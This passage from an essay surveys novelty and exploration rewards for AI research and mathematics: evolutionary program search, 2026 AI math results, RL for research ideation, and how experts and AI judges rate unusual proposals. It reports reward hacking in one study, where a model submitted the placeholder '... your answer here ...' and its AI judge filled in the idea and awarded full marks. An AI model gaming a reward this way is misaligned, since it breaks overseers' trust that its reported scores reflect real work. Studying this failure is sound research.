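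The diversity reward made the players differ from each other, which is a weaker kind of novelty than that of move 37. In eight popular openings, the players chose different moves, but grandmasters already played all of those moves.

### Programs that rewrite programs

The rules of chess and Go determine the available moves, whereas FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) use a language model to write the candidates. These candidates are programs, which may compute a mathematical construction or do a practical job faster. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Both systems then follow the familiar loop of generating, scoring and modifying candidates, but they add a database of earlier programs. Each prompt includes a few of these for the model to build on, and new programs that score well enough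 are added to the database.

AlphaEvolve's exploration incentive is in its database of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up a form of encryption, describes two ways of keeping the stored programs varied. One is MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity. The other divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one successful program can't quickly take over the whole population. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a related system, the database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. These methods affect which programs survive to inspire the next attempt, but they don't reward the language model for novelty.

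*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, provides the most relevant ablations. One of its test problems is to place 26 or 32 circles in a square without overlap to maximize the sum of their radii. A computer can check any arrangement exactly.

| Circles | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with an open 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 26 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| 32 | 2.93794 | 2.93956 |

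On the 32-circle problem, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. On the 26-circle problem, a naive version of the loop eventually matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Versions that showed the model other programs as inspiration could beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that only extended a single line of descent could not. Removing MAP-Elites or changing how programs migrate between islands also affected whether the system beat AlphaEvolve.

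This is fairly good evidence that a varied population helps program search, and it fits the stepping-stone argument, since other programs proved useful for the next attempt. However, the improvement on AlphaEvolve was only about 0.06% for 32 circles. The ablation also measures success against AlphaEvolve's score, and a version that falls just short of it may be almost as good. On two hexagon-packing problems, CodeEvolve's best results were slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's, whichever model it used.

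Giving the model more information can also help. DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), searches the literature before it proposes a change. On a task of predicting molecular properties, evolution without this research raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program appeared in the first generation. With research, the score reached 0.815 after five generations. On a circle-packing task, the final scores were 2.735 without research and 2.981 with it. Both versions evolved a population of programs, so the comparison doesn't test the diversity mechanism, but it supports the sceptics' point that a search can stall because it lacks knowledge available elsewhere.

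By 2026 other groups had adapted the approach to new fields. *CVEvolve* (2026), for example, searches for algorithms that process scientific data. People are still heavily involved in such searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The objective is fixed during each run, but people rewrite it between runs after seeing what went wrong. If a search with a rewritten objective leads to a discovery, the rewriting is partly responsible, and an ablation of the database can't measure how much it contributed.

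### Two counterexamples

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are far more impressive than a slightly better packing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

The largest batch of results, which OpenAI released in October 2026, covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of them, or 21%, were counterexamples. This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples because a machine can try huge numbers of candidates and a single success settles the question. Even the two most famous counterexamples don't seem to have been found by trying every candidate.

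The first is a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: among $n$ points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The best known arrangement came from a rescaled square grid, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the number of pairs per point growing more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of $n$, the new arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

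The grid construction relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists knew the necessary tools well but were surprised that they had consequences for a question about points in a plane. So the proof was very unusual relative to earlier work on this problem, though its ingredients were in the literature. It resembles the imaginary generator's proposal to pair a known deck with a known support, but combining the ingredients took far more skill.

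OpenAI says this was a general-purpose model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". The company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". The model apparently had no archive of varied proofs and received no bonus for unusual ones while working on the problem. OpenAI later measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation, but this does not test the effect of an exploration incentive.

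The second counterexample is short enough to print. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. It predicted that such a function can always be reversed by another polynomial function if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero constant everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a function of three variables for which this fails. With $u = 1 + xy$, it is

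$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} u^3 z + y^2 u(3u+1) \\ y + 3xu^2 z + 3xy^2(3u+1) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the input can't be recovered from that output alone.

Such a quick and reliable test is ideal for the view that varied attempts are enough, but the attempts can't have been close to random. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says that brute force was highly unlikely to find the function. For a typical function of this size, more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant would all have to cancel. Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to understand the function. A cubic polynomial with three different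 linear factors can be split into a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, which is where the three inputs come from. But that explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show how the AI system found the function.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the function. The answer can be checked, but it is not known whether anything in the model's training or instructions rewarded unusual ideas.

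### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI published its 372 results together on October 6, 2026. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of them were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model got a result on roughly one in eleven.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost per result was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

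If the model had only a one in 10,000 chance of solving each problem, a single run at each of the 4,000 would probably have solved none. OpenAI may have made several runs at some problems, but the model evidently had a substantial chance of finding a proof without help for a good share of the problems. A bonus that makes rare outputs more common would add little for those. It might help more with the other 3,600 or so, where nobody has reported trying one.

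Some of the proofs also took routes that the field had not tried. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions with the kind of formula that the usual approach needs. The model's proof does not need to define them at all. Other proofs look more conventional. The write-up of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis in the same release describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though the result was still far stronger than any previously known.

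A three-hour run from a single prompt leaves time for many abandoned attempts. An earlier project, in which Claude produced a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function (the subject of the Riemann hypothesis), gives some idea of what a long run can involve. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the checking to 60 other copies of itself. Anthropic reports that humans mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going", and that this seemed to help because Claude had initially been sceptical that it could make meaningful progress.

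That run plainly involved a lot of exploration, but Anthropic describes persistence and checking, with no reward for being different. The encouragement may have acted partly like an exploration bonus by keeping Claude from giving up too early.

Reinforcement learning could have taught these models to try varied approaches, with or without a novelty reward, but the companies' accounts of the discoveries don't describe the training in enough detail to tell. For the October release, OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Nobody has reported a novelty reward, so the discoveries shouldn't be credited to one, but the models may still have been trained with one.

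### The Riemann hypothesis

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays *Quanta Magazine*'s account that Alpöge produced the claimed proof through months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code.

The scorer in this case was about as good as a scorer can be. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after dozens of people had compiled it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written proof checkers accepted it. Rubinstein also compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,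 2026).

Lean can also check each intermediate result, which prevents months of work from being built on a false one. But a correct lemma may lead nowhere, and Lean can't show whether it brings the final theorem any closer. The stepping-stone problem therefore remains even where proofs can be checked perfectly. Something other than Lean had to determine which of the many true statements were worth pursuing. Alpöge and Claude presumably both contributed to those judgements, but the published accounts leave unclear how much each did.

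The proof's ingredients seem largely familiar, as they were for the unit distance problem. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The way Claude and Alpöge combined these ingredients is harder to follow. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, for which it still relies on the Lean code. Until mathematicians can explain why those statements hold, they can't easily tell which step was unconventional, or whether a more ordinary search would have found it.

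## Whether novelty rewards produce good ideas where no test exists

No program can certify a research proposal, a five-year plan or a short story the way Lean can certify a proof that nobody fully understands. Researchers may eventually run a proposed experiment, but reinforcement learning requires scores for thousands of ideas within days. Researchers have therefore had to base language models' rewards on novelty, a judge's opinion or a mixture of the two. They start with models that tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions.

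### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned the answers into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, as Hu and colleagues did with solutions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models usually compared it to a river.

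These figures overstate the problem, because answers to the same request share a subject even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity. About 80% of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models used the river. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

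Studies that compare models with people also find that models produce a narrower range of ideas or answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They identified four to eight earlier papers behind each of 11,683 published papers, then had nine models propose a new idea from the earlier papers' titles and abstracts. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since they told the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that connect them.

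Ideas that resemble one another can still be good individually. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10% by customers' intent to buy, though they also resembled one another more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the usual novelty scores can't detect this similarity because they rate one idea at a time. A thousand researchers could all receive the same idea, and it would still score as novel if it were far from anything published. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found repetition even among 24 researchers. A model suggested one research direction to each, and four of them received directions that repeated one another.

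### Spreading the answers out

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, and all of them spread the answers' vectors further apart. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of spread. However, the effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify.

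Verbalized sampling is another prompting method, in which the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse.

Other methods change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) resets some of a finished model's layers to their pre-trained state. The model then gives a wider range of correct answers with little loss of accuracy, so later training seems to have suppressed some variety that the model still had. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand, which kept its attempts at mathematics and programming problems diverse during later reinforcement learning. Neither method rewards novelty, so a novelty reward has to do more than restore variety to justify its risks.

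### Paying for distance from the literature

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made novelty the main objective in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote eight ideas for each research question, and an online search fetched four related papers. If $e$ is the vector for an idea and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the vectors for the papers, the idea's score is

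$$S = 10\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(e, w_j)\right),$$

with any result outside the range from 0 to 10 moved to the nearer end. The novelty reward is 1 if $S$ is above 5 and 0 otherwise. The model earns another 1 for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format, and the total reward is the sum. Nothing in it depends on whether the idea would work.

An idea with an average similarity of 0.45 to the four papers scores 5.5 and earns the novelty reward, while one with an average of 0.55 scores 4.5 and doesn't. The advantage of a pass mark over a plain distance reward is that it doesn't push the model to make ideas stranger once they pass, since an idea that scores 5.1 earns the same reward as one that scores 9.

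The average is a weak measure of originality, though. Suppose an idea copies one of the four papers, with a similarity of 1, and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others. Its average is 0.475, so it passes. It would not earn the bonus that Hu and colleagues used for mathematics, which depends on the closest match.

A model could also pass by going off topic. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a typical similarity of 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests, which would score 8.9 here. Different ideas in answer to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7, so they would score 3 and fail. Similarities vary with the embedding model and the kind of text, so the exact figures may differ for research papers. But going off topic is plainly an easy way to score well, as wandering off was for the robot in the maze without outer walls.

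Training raised the average novelty score from 49.36 to 62.06, so a model can evidently learn from search results, without correct answers, to write ideas that score as further from the literature. Whether the ideas were also better is unclear, because the reported gain is in novelty, the quality that was rewarded, and was measured on the training questions. The study describes only one example, a task to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. The first proposal combined two standard components, and the later one added a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine". The later proposal is more specific, but nobody built either system.

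The study warns that optimising novelty alone risks implausible ideas, and it recommends adding rewards for rigour or feasibility. Its benchmark results support this recommendation, since the highest feasibility score of any model was 22.90, compared with 51.36 for effectiveness.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, include such terms. Their agent receives the title of a research grant and takes up to five actions before submitting a proposal. It can search the literature, hold a simulated debate with a colleague or challenge an assumption, and it chooses how adventurously to do each. The reward is

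$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}(R_P + R_F + R_R),$$

where $R_P$ is distance from prior work, $R_F$ is feasibility and $R_R$ is relevance to the problem. A proposal's feasibility is that of its least feasible phase, so one impossible step can't hide among several easy ones.

Adding the terms still allows high novelty to make up for a bad plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, a proposal that scores 1.0 for distance, 0.1 for feasibility and 0.7 for relevance has the same average, 0.6, as one that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying the scores, as Albalak and colleagues do with novelty and quality, would give the first proposal 0.07 and the second 0.21.

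Kargupta and colleagues report that the trained agent covered 27.8% more research directions than its base model and improved by up to 66.2 percentage points on originality and 32.0 on predicted impact. More random sampling alone did not have the same benefit. These results are encouraging for a reward that balances novelty against other qualities, but the comparison with the base model doesn't separate the effect of the novelty term from that of the reward's other two terms. The proposals also describe several years of work, so their impact remains a prediction.

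Some open-ended products allow a partial test. *CreativeGame* (2026), a system for inventing computer games, halves a game's reward if the game fails to run. The rest of the reward favours new game mechanics and penalises cosmetic changes. Its designers gave a language model's creativity score a weight of only 0.15, because such models tended to score everything 7 out of 10 and because optimising for their scores yields games that only "sound creative".

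### A judge that supplied the missing idea

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) scored proposals by whether they matched published methods rather than by novelty, on the grounds that language models are better at recognising similarity. They collected machine-learning papers that appeared after the knowledge cutoff of their model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model saw only the problem each paper addressed and had to propose a solution. Two copies of a larger model then debated whether the proposal matched the paper's central method, and a third copy read the debate and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

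A model gets this reward for rediscovering a published paper's idea. The paper's acceptance at a leading conference gives some assurance of quality, which distance from the literature can't give. But a better idea that nobody has published gets no reward. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward might favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

In one training run, the model learned to earn the reward without proposing an idea. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and reached almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The model was writing the placeholder "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the paper's abstract, was also a language model, and language models tend to complete unfinished text. It filled in the missing idea, compared its own version with the abstract, found an excellent match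 and awarded the point.

The reward curve looked like a breakthrough, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the answers that had earned full marks. They changed the judge to block it. They also saw more ordinary reward hacking, such as very long ideas and vague ones. An earlier judge, which imitated how a conference reviewer assesses novelty, led to answers crafted to look novel.

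Salimi and colleagues chose the final judge by testing more than 50 prompting strategies on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. Of the ideas that a single judge accepted, 85% were real matches. Every idea that the debating judges accepted was a real match, but they accepted only 30% of the real matches. The researchers still preferred the debating judges, because training reinforces any idea that a judge wrongly accepts.

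The perfect score may overstate the judge's reliability. The judge's overall accuracy of 78% implies that it accepted only about 17 ideas in each run, and 17 correct acceptances out of 17 are compatible with an error rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also used the same examples to choose among designs. In addition, training pushes a model toward ideas that the judge wrongly accepts, and a fixed set of examples may not contain such ideas.

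Even so, experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than the base model's, 3.43 against 2.83 out of 5, and slightly less feasible. The trained model had the advantage of picking the most novel of its ten attempts. But automatic novelty scores also rose without this selection, so rewarding a model for matching good papers may make its ideas less conventional even when it isn't rewarded directly for novelty.

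Stories can't be checked against a published answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains models on creative writing and counselling with rewards learned from people's preferences. It identifies reward hacking when the reward rises while the score on a separate benchmark falls. A large model searches the outputs for new exploits, and a smaller one checks every later answer for them. This can catch cheating with placeholders, but it depends on the benchmark correctly scoring good writing that the reward model misjudges. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges agreed less well with people when the answers being compared were similar in quality, and also when people disagreed among themselves. People often disagree in this way about unconventional work.

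### Putting a price on hints

None of these experiments measures how likely a model is to have a particular good idea without help. Repeated sampling can't measure that probability either if it is tiny. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses a game similar to Twenty Questions. One language model, the generator, tries to arrive at the main idea of a recent paper it hasn't seen. Another, the guide, has a summary of the paper.

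1. The generator asks a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
2. The guide picks an answer, which is all it can communicate.
3. The generator pays $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that answer.
4. The generator asks further questions until it submits an idea, and a judge decides whether the idea matches the paper's. If the judge would accept it with probability $q$, the generator pays another $-\log_2 q$ bits.

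An answer to which the generator assigned a 50% probability adds 1 bit, and one to which it assigned a 1 in 1,024 probability adds 10. Wen and colleagues illustrate the game with ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks. The first question is about the field, and the generator assigns computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which adds 1.74 bits. Three questions lead to the idea, for a total of 7.38 bits.

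Now remove the guide and let the generator draw each answer at random according to its own probabilities. The chance of drawing the same answers is the product of those probabilities, which is $2^{-K}$ for a total cost of $K$ bits. For the ResNet example, that is about one in 167. The generator might also reach the idea through other answers, so this is a lower limit. Averaged over many guided runs,

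$$P(\text{success without the guide}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right] \ge 2^{-\mathbb{E}[K]}.$$

If the expected number of bits is $K$, the chance is therefore at least $2^{-K}$. The middle expression can be much larger than the last one. For example, if half the runs take 10 bits and half take 30, the average of 20 bits guarantees a chance of at least about one in a million, but the middle expression guarantees about one in 2,000.

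Wen and colleagues tested five generators on 87 deep-learning papers that had topped Hugging Face's daily list between May and September 2026. They removed any paper that a generator could recall from its title. To succeed, a generator had to recover the paper's main research object and its defining mechanism, but not the paper's wording or results. The table gives median costs for four of the generators and for an ensemble that picks one of the best three at random.

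| Generator | Median cost | Guaranteed chance per unaided attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 69.9 bits | 1 in $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Opus 5 | 70.4 bits | 1 in $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 bits | 1 in $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 bits | 1 in $6.7 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Ensemble of the first three | 55.8 bits | 1 in $6.3 \times 10^{16}$ |

At the ensemble's guaranteed rate, it would take about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of reproducing a given paper's idea, which would cost about 1.9 quadrillion dollars at one cent per attempt. The true rate could be much higher, since a better guide or better questions would raise the guaranteed rate without changing the model.

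The ensemble beat the best single model by 14.1 bits, a factor of about 18,000, even though models tend to give similar answers. Picking one of three models at random adds at most 1.6 bits compared with using the closest model for each idea, so the ensemble gains whenever one model is much closer to an idea than the others. Luck in individual runs explains some of this advantage, but when Wen and colleagues combined two runs of Opus 5 on a separate set of 40 papers, the median fell by only 2.2 bits. The models therefore seem to differ usefully in which research ideas they can easily produce.

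Each tiny probability is for one target idea, so a model could still have good ideas often. If there were $2^{70}$ good ideas and a model always picked one of them at random, every attempt would succeed, but the probability of any particular idea would be $2^{-70}$, or 70 bits. Wen and colleagues therefore call the number of bits "a measure of generation capability, rather than a threshold for autonomous generation". The method also depends on an AI judge, and some of the successful ideas were vaguely worded. It doesn't test whether the model can tell which of its ideas would work.

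### What the bits imply for exploration

The dispute about support is over whether a model's probability of producing such an idea is zero, and these results put a lower limit on that probability. The limit is far higher for an idea than for any particular wording of it. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce the summaries word for word, against 102 for the ideas. Still, a lower limit of one in $10^{21}$ is too small to show that anyone could find the idea by sampling. The sceptics may still be right that such ideas are out of reach in practice, but a lower limit can't prove that, because the true probability could be much higher.

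Post-training can greatly change the number of bits. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model, but the median on the 40 other papers fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3, which raises the guarantee by a factor of about $10^{14}$. The standard for these papers was looser and required only the right research direction and a concrete idea. The newer model may have become better at inventing, asking useful questions or assigning probabilities, and this comparison can't distinguish between these. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the base model fixes what later training can make likely.

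Wen and colleagues didn't train any model with an exploration incentive. In their closest experiment, they let GPT-6 Astra submit eight distinct ideas at once instead of one. The median number of bits needed to find the right direction fell from 63.7 to 53.1, but the number needed to recover the full idea barely changed, from 75.3 to 74.9. Variety seems to have helped the model find the general direction but not the mechanism.

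Measured in bits, a general novelty bonus can contribute little to finding one particular idea. The factor of 100 it could reach in the earlier example is worth 6.6 bits, which would leave about 63 of the 70 bits needed. The rest has to come from information about which unusual ideas are good. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit on average, so 63 bits correspond to at least 63 such answers, even from someone who knows the target. Experiments and reading can also supply information, but rarely as directly.

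Priced Guidance would make a good test of a novelty reward. Researchers could train two copies of a model on older literature, one with the reward and one without, and compare their costs for the ideas in later papers. If the reward only made the model stranger, the rewarded copy's costs should be the same or higher. Lower costs would be the first solid sign that the reward had moved probability towards ideas that a field went on to value. The test would be biased towards popular papers, however, and would give no credit to a model that had learned to propose something better than what the field did next.

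## How to judge the quality of an unfamiliar proposal

A novelty reward is useful only if someone can pick out the good proposals among the strange ones. Experts and language models are the usual choice of judge, but they learned what good work looks like from much the same record that shaped the fixed objective. The footbridge firm could ask an engineer to judge the folded shell instead of trusting its scorer, but that engineer has probably spent a career on beams. The firm still can't ignore the engineer's doubts, because most unusual bridges are worse. A judge who marks down everything strange will usually be right but will also reject the shell. A proof checker can assess correctness without this bias, but few proposals can be checked that way.

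### How experts treat novel proposals

The most careful evidence on experts comes from Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They redesigned the first stage of a grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its novelty would be one half.

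The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little more novelty raised the score among the less novel ones. *Evaluating Novelty*, a 2017 study of the panels that choose research and development projects, similarly argues that organisations favour moderate novelty.

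It is harder to say whether this is a bias. Boudreau and colleagues think the evaluators misunderstood ideas from outside the established approach, but nobody observed the proposals' true quality, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average. The estimate also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, because the statistical controls required information that was available only for applicants from within the school. Evaluators closer to the subject wouldn't have given higher scores, since researchers scored proposals near their own expertise lower. Mistakes of this kind also rarely come to light. The firm never studied its shell, and applicants drop between a third and a half of rejected proposals.

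### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts don't always resist ideas that are novel, or at least seem novel. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers each write an idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left only about 5%, and ranked those that remained. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style. In a small check, experts identified the source of the rewritten ideas only half the time, no better than guessing. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and perhaps slightly lower for feasibility.

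The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), is more informative. It randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. New reviewers then judged the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
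|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, that difference could be due to chance. So the study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it doesn't establish whether those ideas were worse than the human ones.

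Reviewers who read only the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. Once reviewers could see results, they also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak experiments. Six AI ideas called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. The fall in novelty scores is odd because the core methods hadn't changed. When reviewers score the novelty of a short proposal, they may partly be scoring how promising it seems.

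Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This is a problem for training a model on experts' first impressions. The size of the gap may not carry over to 2026, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models and all the ideas were about prompting. But a better generator wouldn't by itself make reviewers better at predicting experimental results.

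### Ideas that only look new

A proposal can also seem novel because the judge doesn't know its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for it. The experts found that 24% of the documents matched the method of earlier work step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure was 36% with the cases where those authors couldn't be reached.

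Two of the confirmed cases were among the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues published with their 2024 study. In one, the "resonance graph" corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a published paper. Reviewers in the 2024 study had been asked how novel the proposals were, which is a different task from searching for a source.

The instruction to presume plagiarism could have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five. The experts also didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so there is no human rate to compare with the 24%. Still, a check that finds a fifth or more of apparently new proposals in the literature is worth the effort.

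Automating the check is difficult mainly because the software has to find the right paper. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of known papers and tested several detectors on them. Language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the source paper, but when they had to search for it themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it was tested on. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a newer approach that retrieves papers and compares their full text with a proposal claim by claim, but it had not yet measured how well its verdicts agree with those of human reviewers.

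### What AI judges reward

AI judges often replace experts during training, but they have biases other than the experts' aversion to novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that their novelty ratings cluster around "medium", even when their reasoning resembles people's. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the same clustering, along with a preference for machine-written work. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a difference that the experts' assessments did not support.

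Other studies support this. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, but specialists preferred the questions behind real papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) took the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written one. Human annotators chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. The disagreement is probably smaller for typical pairs, since these were the most extreme.

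Some evidence suggests that AI judges undervalue novelty when they have to choose. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and Ji (2025) had language models compare papers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Pairwise comparison was better at identifying papers that later had a high impact, but the selected papers covered less novel topics.

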